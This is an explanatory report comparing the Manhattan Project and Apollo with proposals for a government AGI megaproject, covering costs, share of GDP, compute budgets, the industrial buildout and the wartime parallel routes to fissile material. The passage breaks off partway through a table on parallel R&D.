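# Where Manhattan Project and Apollo analogies fit and fail for AGI

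## What were the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and why are they proposed as models for AGI?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Apollo was the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Both were megaprojects, meaning very large, centrally directed programmes, each with its own budget and organisation and one stated goal. Since 2024, American officials, advisers and analysts have named one or the other as the model for a government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do.

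### The Manhattan Project

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congressional Research Service, compared the two projects. In 1939, some scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic weapon and urged the United States to speed up its own research. President Franklin D. Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war, and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers, the army's construction branch, set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the project, with General Leslie Groves in charge.

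An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Nobody was sure which could be produced in time, so the Army built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes how eminent scientists worked with industry, the military and tens of thousands of ordinary Americans.

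Manhattan Project scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered a few days after the second. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the field, and the Army handed it the production plants in January 1947, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Early planners expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, nearly fifteen times as much.

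### Apollo

Congress founded NASA, the civilian space agency, in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. NASA considered a crewed lunar landing as early as 1959 and began concept studies in 1960. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* attributes NASA's quick yes to the studies it had already done. Kennedy then proposed the goal to Congress, which funded it.

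NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a copy of a NASA history. James Webb, NASA's head, kept up the program's momentum through good relations with key members of Congress and with Lyndon Johnson, who became president in 1963. According to the same history, NASA's leaders saw the task at the outset as enormous but technically and financially feasible.

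Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972, and NASA requested no Apollo funding for 1974 because the programme had met its objectives. Apollo was conducted in public and under civilian management, which is the main reason some people prefer it to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI.

### What the two projects cost

The Congressional Research Service put both projects on one scale:

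| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by | Roosevelt, 1942 | Kennedy and Congress, 1961 |
| Run by | Army Corps of Engineers | NASA |
| Fiscal years counted | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Result | Working bombs by July 1945 | Six crewed Moon landings |
| Cost in the money of the day | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
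| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The last two rows show that each project took about the same share of the economy at its peak, but the Manhattan Project took a smaller share of the federal budget. This is because the federal government was spending a far larger part of national income during World War II than in 1966.

Other estimates of Apollo's cost are higher. The Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Most of the difference from Stine's $98 billion comes from this wider definition of the programme, a later base year, and a price index specific to aerospace projects. Neither total is wrong, but a fair comparison of Apollo and the Manhattan Project requires costs calculated on the same basis.

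Writers give Apollo's peak share of GDP sometimes as 0.4% and sometimes as 0.8% because of a similar difference in scope. The smaller figure covers only Apollo, which received $3.0 billion in 1966. The larger, used in Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, covers all of NASA, including its other spacecraft and its aeronautics. OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* lists $5.9 billion of NASA outlays for that year. Both sums and their percentages imply an economy of roughly $750 billion, so the two figures are consistent. (Stine gives a lower total for NASA, $4.5 billion, which would be about 0.6% of GDP.) Apollo's 2.2% share of the federal budget was likewise about half of NASA's, which an estimate in CBS News' *Apollo 11* puts at about 4.4%.

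These figures are peaks that did not last. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that each project consumed about 0.4% of GDP "annually", which overstates both. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of American GDP in mid-2025 would be about $122 billion a year, and 0.8% about $244 billion. Investment in American AI data centres, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

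### AGI, compute and model weights

People define AGI differently. Some mean a system about as capable as a competent professional at most desk work, while others mean one that is better than the best expert at everything. A project to build the first could finish years before a project to build the second.

The firms that most resemble the Manhattan Project or Apollo are the frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability. The leading American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private-sector businesses that sell products.

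Compute means both the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the work those chips do. Researchers measure that work by counting arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A government that wanted all the country's chips in one place would therefore have to deal with many owners besides the best-known developers.

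Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others guard theirs closely, since a thief with the file would have most of what the developer paid for in the training run.

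### Who invokes the two models for AI

The most explicit proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its twelve members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November of that year. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners used a demanding definition of AGI, under which it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

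They named two specific measures. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense should give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government make suppliers fill its orders before other customers'. Groves had a comparable priority rating for the bomb. But neither measure requires secrecy, a general in command or a government laboratory, and the companies would go on doing the work.

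Energy Secretary Chris Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which itself dates from the wartime project (ORNL, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*). In WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, he says the likeness is that the United States is in a race it must win. The practical announcement that day concerned nuclear power for AI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside him, and scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out models that private companies had built.

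In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared it to Apollo. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents, and to apply it to at least twenty problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Unlike the commission, it does not set a goal of building AGI. It also provided no new money and depends on funds that Congress makes available. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects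 by July 2026. Even if agencies spent all of it in one year, its share of the economy would be about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

Outside government, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running such a project. Chessen and Martell, two former officials, want a megaproject modelled on Apollo instead. They describe the Manhattan Project as classified, military and aimed at a single use, and they expect secret, centralised AGI development to destroy public trust and feed a militarised race with China. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has won out over dozens of other analogies for AI and is influencing policy for the worse. Some people use the name without proposing to build AGI. Scott (2026), for example, calls in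 *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* for a response to the dangers of AI on a "Manhattan Project" scale.

### How to test an analogy

Stine was writing about energy, not AI. In 2009, members of Congress wanted a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", and the House voted down a version of it by 256 to 172. The bill had seven technical aims, from cheaper alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion. To see whether the name fitted, Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with decades of federal energy research on four points: funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal, and who the customer was.

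Funding explains less of the two projects' success than one might expect. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average, and over 35 years it spent $118 billion, more than on either megaproject. Yet most observers rate the energy programmes as less successful. Money may still have mattered, since energy research took no more than 0.1% of GDP even in its peak year. But the programmes also differed greatly in their goals and customers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and the government was the customer, so neither had to sell a product at a competitive price. New energy technology had to be clean, varied in its sources and commercially viable all at once, and private firms and households had to choose to buy it.

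Applying that reasoning to AI means identifying a feature that mattered in the old project, working out why it helped, and checking whether AI has the conditions it depended on. For example, government purchasing helped the bomb project because the Army needed the weapon whatever it cost. It could not do the same for solar panels or new fuels because the government was not their main buyer.

The method also helps identify analogies that match only part of the original project. Chessen and Martell's programme would be public and civilian, like Apollo, but it would also spread AI through the economy, fund neglected research, improve safety, collect data, build power stations, develop civilian uses and conduct diplomacy with China. Each aim may be worthwhile, but together they look much more like the energy programmes than like a single Moon landing. Apollo's record is therefore weak evidence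 that the programme would succeed.

"Manhattan Project" can mean just spending a lot of money quickly, or it can also include secrecy, military command and a single organisation that absorbs all its rivals. Berg and Ho use it to mean a project that the government starts and that pools private AI resources and invests in compute at a historical share of GDP. They leave open how secret it would be and how far it would rely on private firms.

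Berg and Ho's figures show why even spending and pooling need to be tested separately. They estimate that spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, several thousand times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If one organisation instead took over compute that American firms would have bought anyway, the largest project would have four or five times as much compute, even with no increase in the total. Berg and Ho assume ample political support for both, and they concede that the smaller trial runs needed before a giant one take time that money cannot easily shorten. Their estimate covers only compute, so it does not show whether a run of that size would produce AGI.

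Secrecy and military command also don't follow from either. Apollo matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but it was televised and had a civilian in charge. An army could run a small classified AI laboratory for a tiny fraction of the cost.

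## How much of the Manhattan Project was science, and how much was industrial production?

Measured by spending, the Manhattan Project was mostly industrial production. About five-sixths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the fissile material, and only about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos.

### Where the money went

Historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down spending by site through 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same costs and traces them to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

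| | Cost, millions of 1940s dollars | Share of total | Part of the cost that went on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials (uranium, graphite, fluorine and others) | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
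| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

The total is lower than the usual $2.2 billion because it leaves out 1946. Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant", but Wellerstein's best guess is that it means construction and large one-off purchases, not running costs such as wages and electricity. On that reading, nearly three-quarters of the money bought a system that could keep producing bombs. Brookings divides the cost by the four devices completed in 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but a fifth device would have cost far less because the plants already existed.

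Some of Oak Ridge's budget paid for science, including $27 million for a laboratory with a pilot reactor. Adding that to Los Alamos and the other research brings the scientific share to about 9%. This figure is approximate because engineers also did a good deal of applied research while designing the plants.

### Why fissile material took whole industries

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the first uranium bomb needed. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, and the weights differ by little more than 1%.

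K-25, the most expensive plant at Oak Ridge, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, so the lighter ones get through slightly more often. At best, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by √(352/349), or about 1.0043. To get from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235, the ratio has to rise about 1,240-fold, which would take more than 1,600 passes even with perfect barriers. A physicist could work this out on paper in an afternoon, but carrying out the separation required a vast plant full of pumps and leak-tight pipes, and a barrier that the corrosive gas would not destroy.

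Oak Ridge also separated uranium with magnets and with heat. Wellerstein cites power records, found by Cameron Reed, that put the site's share of the country's electricity at about 0.9%, far below the one-seventh that people sometimes claim.

Hanford made plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, but a ton of uranium fuel yielded well under a kilogram. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two with ordinary reactions. But the used fuel was so radioactive that operators had to do the chemistry by remote control from behind thick concrete.

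### Workers, priority ratings and borrowed silver

The project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after it had been mostly a plan on paper. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes the number from a once-secret report on personnel. Los Alamos barely registers on the report's employment chart, with a couple of thousand people at most. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and 6,000 in Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

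Contractors had to hire far more than 125,000 people to reach that peak because workers kept leaving, and by the end of 1946 they had made about 610,000 hires. At Hanford, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month, with three resigning for every one dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, at 26%, and only 2% complained about pay. At Oak Ridge, monthly turnover was 17% in construction and 6.6% among the people who ran the plants. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or about one in every 250 Americans. He assumes similar turnover across the whole project, and some of the hires may have been the same people coming back.

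The armed forces were already competing for the steel, copper and labour that the plants needed, so the government rationed supplies with priority ratings. In September 1942 Groves got authority to use AAA, the top rating, when a shortage threatened to delay the work. Berg and Ho liken this to the Defense Production Act, the law that authorizes today's DX rating.

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge needed thousands of tons of metal for its magnet coils. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the Army roughly 14,000 tons of silver from its vaults, which conducts electricity even better. The Army returned almost all of it after the war.

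The government could favour the bomb in this way without taking much from the rest of the war effort because the project was a small part of it. In 1996 dollars, the project cost about $20 billion up to August 1945, while the country spent $64 billion on tanks and $3.3 trillion on the whole war, according to Brookings.

### Why people remember it as science

Wellerstein (2013) argues in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that most of the project's effort went into engineering and construction. People who call for a new Manhattan Project usually think of the original as a triumph of applied science, but the military, the civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists all had to contribute. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress much the same in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

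Wellerstein's best evidence is Germany. German physicists made some mistakes but were not far behind in their understanding of a bomb. Germany never turned that laboratory knowledge into an industrial programme, and Wellerstein considers this much more important than whether its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, fully understood chain reactions.

He blames secrecy for part of the popular picture. After the war, the American government could safely publish the basic physics because physicists around the world already knew it. The government kept the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering secret, so the official account made the bomb look like a feat of physics.

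Insiders also underestimated the industrial work. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that the bomb would cost about $400 million, but it cost five times as much.

The budget is limited evidence because it measures how much each part of the project cost, not how difficult or decisive it was. Los Alamos was cheap, but the plutonium would have been useless without a working design. Wellerstein accepts this and does not play down the scientists' contribution. His figures still show that a country needed production plants as well as the right physics to build a bomb. An AGI project would resemble the Manhattan Project in this respect if it also depended on an industrial buildout that only a state could provide.

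### AI's buildout on the same scale

AI has an industrial side, since developers need enormous numbers of chips, buildings to house them, and power. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Berg and Ho convert the historical peaks of 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP to $122 billion and $244 billion a year, based on an American economy of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. The economy has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats $1 trillion as about 3% of American GDP, which implies an economy of roughly $33 trillion. With an economy of that size, the same shares of GDP come to about $130 billion and $260 billion a year.

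The closest match for 2026 is investment inside the United States. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure accounted for about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 1.4% for that quarter, but this covers all computing infrastructure, including what companies would have bought without an AI boom.

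Worldwide figures are much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These company-wide totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon, for example, invested $79 billion that quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud business. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

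| | Where | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to 2026 | United States | about $130 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, applied to 2026 | United States | about $260 billion | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure, first quarter of 2026 | United States | about $260 billion | about 0.8% |
| Four largest technology investors, 2026, all purposes | Worldwide | $720–740 billion | Not comparable |
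| All AI capital spending, 2026 | Worldwide | approaching $1 trillion | Not comparable |

The American and world estimates for AI do not quite match. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the big cloud companies' investment is in the United States. If that were true of all AI spending, the American total would be about 2% of GDP. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since spending rose quickly after the first quarter, and some is due to definition, since Epoch AI counts only computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI. Either way, companies are investing two to five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, and most of the money is private.

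One frontier developer now spends a good fraction of a Manhattan Project by itself. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about 30% of the wartime project's peak share. (Anthropic rents much of its compute from the big cloud companies, so this cannot simply be added to their investments.)

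The AI buildout also relies on equipment with a shorter life than Oak Ridge's K-25 plant, which enriched uranium until 1985. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, according to Fitzgerald. A government that bought its own chips would have to keep replacing them. Much of the compute is also used for things other than frontier AI, such as recommending videos and advertisements, according to Epoch AI.

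### What training run could a state afford?

Berg and Ho's estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations comes from a short calculation:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

They assume that 80% of the three-year budget buys hardware, and that chip performance per dollar improves 30% each year. A dollar of hardware initially performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. The project then runs all this hardware at 40% of its maximum speed for one training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The final doubling comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster.

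In their second method, the government pools all the AI chips that Americans were on course to buy anyway. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a standard Nvidia chip of 2023), enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 falls between the two methods' results and is about 500 times the largest run they knew of. They thought this would put the country roughly two years ahead of schedule.

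Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, about 1.5% of US electricity generation and a somewhat larger share than Oak Ridge took. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average.

Several of these assumptions have become outdated since July 2025. Berg and Ho expected annual spending on AI hardware in the United States to average about $230 billion through 2027, so an Apollo-sized budget would have roughly doubled it. That budget is now about a quarter of what companies worldwide are spending on AI chips and data centres. Compute has also become harder to get. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as a binding constraint. Berg and Ho concede that they left out a national project's effect on prices. A large new buyer would push prices up further and get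 fewer chips for its money.

The more basic problem is that they measured progress by the size of the largest training run, which recent evidence suggests is a poor measure.

### Does AGI need a fixed amount of compute?

A bomb of a given design will not explode without a minimum amount of fissile material (uranium or plutonium), however skilled its builders. Better designs could reduce that amount, but only so far. After the plutonium test in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of the first bomb and using it to make several bombs of a more efficient type. According to Wellerstein, Groves refused because he did not want to wait.

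In AI, the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, and nobody has found a lower limit. The best recent evidence is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credits algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that produce more capability from the same number of operations.

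Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the later stage, in which models learn by trial and error.

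Berg and Ho's method implies that enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would cost about $0.8 billion at mid-2025 prices. That is less than 1% of one year of a Manhattan-sized budget, and many companies could afford it. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations would be more than a thousand times larger, but there is no reliable way to tell what the extra operations would achieve.

Kaplan's disclosure covers most, but not all, of the models that one company, Anthropic, has released, and it does not cover unreleased models. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes the later stage of training, so the company is not hiding a large amount of compute there. But a reply in the same discussion points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement.

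Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his account because a company needs compute for much more than the final training run. Researchers find better methods by trying many ideas, and each trial uses chips. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, while a typical training run uses less than $1 billion of chips, which suggests that most of its compute goes to experiments and to running models for customers.

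In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) borrows a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds it up by about 46%, and doubling both doubles the speed. The exponents are rough, but the general idea is sound, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

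Some new methods also help only developers who already have a lot of compute. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. So algorithmic progress does not necessarily let a small laboratory catch up.

Compute is only partly comparable to fissile material. No known quantity of compute would guarantee AGI, and a government that controlled the largest data centres could not be sure that nobody else would build AGI with less. Having more compute is still a real advantage, because it lets developers try more ideas.

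### What a state could add

Money is probably what AI's buildout needs least from a government. Campbell Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the four largest investors' free cash flow, the cash left after their investments, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. If investors lost patience, public money could matter much more.

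Power is a better candidate. Companies can build a data centre in under two years, but Berg and Ho cite a historical norm of about five years for a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts. They think a government could shorten the wait by using the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for gas turbines. It could also take power from existing plants. They estimate that supplying a 7.4-gigawatt site would mean diverting about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania, on top of what developers had already planned there.

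Easier permitting would probably help too, though how much is harder to say. The wartime Army took the land it wanted and made the residents leave. A modern government could open federal land to data centres and speed up approvals for power lines without going that far, but state and local authorities would still control many of the decisions.

A government priority rating would be less useful for chips than it was for steel. Most of the Manhattan Project's suppliers were American, and Groves could have his orders filled before those of their other customers. The most advanced AI chips come largely from Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. An American priority rating cannot compel a factory in either place. Within the United States, it could move a national project to the front of the queue for chips, but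 it would not increase the supply. The companies that lost their place would include the ones already closest to building AGI.

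## Why did the Manhattan Project pursue several technical routes at once?

The Manhattan Project built so many plants partly because its leaders did not know which way of making fissile material would work and believed they had no time to try the methods one after another. So they funded several rival methods at once, which economists call a parallel approach.

### Five routes to fissile material

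By spring 1942, scientists had five methods that seemed about ready for pilot plants. Three of them separated uranium-235 from the rest of natural uranium:

- Gaseous diffusion was K-25's method, with porous barriers.
- A centrifuge spun the gas in a fast-turning cylinder, much as a dairy separates cream, so that the lighter molecules collected near the centre.
- Electromagnetic separation sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter ones more, and caught the two kinds in different containers.

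The other two methods made plutonium in a "pile", the early name for a nuclear reactor. A pile needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium. One design used graphite and the other used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped Bush direct the research. Physicist Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), summarises a memorandum that Conant sent to Bush on 14 May 1942. Conant judged the five methods about equally likely to succeed and estimated that taking them all to production would cost $500 million. He expected some to prove faster than others but could not tell which, and he thought Germany might be ahead. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his warning that dropping any of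 the methods might mean unknowingly "betting on the slower horse".

On 23 May the scientists in charge recommended pushing ahead with all five methods. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) counts four because it treats the two piles as one. Roosevelt approved the expanded programme on 17 June.

Expert opinion changed so often that Conant's caution looks right. In 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. In 1942 an American committee considered relying solely on electromagnetic separation, until Conant talked its members out of it. Late that year a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could make enough uranium to matter. By mid-1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion.

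### What became of each route

| Route | What project leaders did | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Cancelled it in November 1942 | Nothing during the war |
| Heavy-water pile | Kept it in reserve and built plants to make heavy water | Insurance in case graphite failed |
| Graphite pile | Built it at full scale at Hanford | Plutonium for the New Mexico test and the Nagasaki bomb |
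| Electromagnetic separation | Built it at full scale as Y-12 | Final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion | Built it at full scale as K-25, then lowered its target | Partly enriched uranium for Y-12 |
| Thermal diffusion | Rejected it early, then added it in 1944 as S-50 | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |

The centrifuge received much of the early money for separating uranium. But the trial machines vibrated so badly that parts kept failing, and a production plant might have needed tens of thousands of machines. The project dropped the centrifuge, though Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. A project with a deadline can be right to drop a technology that eventually turns out to be the best one.

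Heavy water was a better moderator than graphite, but a plutonium plant would have needed enormous amounts of it. The only available supply was a small amount the British had smuggled out of France. Arthur Compton, who ran the pile research, went ahead with graphite, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's graphite pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Groves sent the three surviving methods to full-scale production without first completing the usual pilot plants. When Y-12 started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked and its magnet coils short-circuited, and Groves had to shut down the first production unit. Having several routes protected the project against such failures from rushed engineering as well as against mistakes in the physics.

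### How the uranium plants came to run in series

K-25 was in trouble too, because nobody could make a good enough barrier. In late summer 1943 project leaders gave up on producing bomb-grade uranium there. They planned instead to enrich uranium to about 50% at K-25 and send it to Y-12 for the final enrichment.

Thermal diffusion joined them a year later. Physicist Philip Abelson had put a liquid uranium compound between two upright pipes, one inside the other, and heated the inner pipe with steam and cooled the outer one with water. The lighter uranium gathered near the hot wall and rose to the top. A government committee had passed over the method in 1940, and in 1942 Bush and Conant decided it would take too long. Abelson continued because the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines, supported him.

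In 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out to Groves that thermal diffusion could enrich uranium slightly and another plant could then enrich it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to start up a plant with 2,142 of Abelson's columns, about twenty times as many as Abelson had. The steam came from K-25's power station, which was nearly complete.

By April 1945 the best sequence was clear, and uranium went from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12. The plants could be linked because each produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, which the next could enrich further. The Smyth Report explains why a combination of methods can work better than any single one. The early stages handle the most material, so equipment size and power use matter most. The later stages handle much less, so ease of operation and the time material spends in the plant matter more.

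Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium bomb. Thermal diffusion alone seems to have brought it forward by only about a week, so any larger benefit must have come from joining K-25 to Y-12. Lenfle also says the project moved from competing methods to combined ones in the crisis of summer 1944, but the decision on K-25 shows that this change had begun a year earlier.

### The plutonium gun and implosion

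Los Alamos also pursued more than one bomb design at once. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, and together they are large enough for an explosive chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still coming together, the bomb fizzles. An implosion bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that crush it. This is much faster, but the force has to be almost perfectly even on all sides.

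The laboratory put most of its early effort into a plutonium gun because that was the harder version to build, and once it worked, the design would need only minor changes for uranium. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion as a backup. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a faster implosion would be more even and need less plutonium, and Oppenheimer gave the work more support.

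In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. The plutonium's atoms split spontaneously about five times as often as those in earlier samples, which scientists had made in a particle accelerator. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the cause, which is that some plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 often splits by itself and releases neutrons, and a gun-type bomb would bring the pieces of plutonium together too slowly to keep those neutrons from setting off the reaction early.

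Project leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. They could now make plutonium but had no working bomb design for it. The uranium gun was promising, but they didn't have enough uranium. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. For the next month, he also kept the gun team ready to resume work quickly in case the new measurements were wrong.

Los Alamos successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later. If it had only begun studying implosion after the gun design failed, Hanford's plutonium probably could not have been used in a bomb before the war ended.

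### When a parallel approach pays

After the war, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, used the bomb project as an example of how to manage uncertain research. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

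Scherer reworks an example Nelson gave in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force values each month saved at $1 million.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
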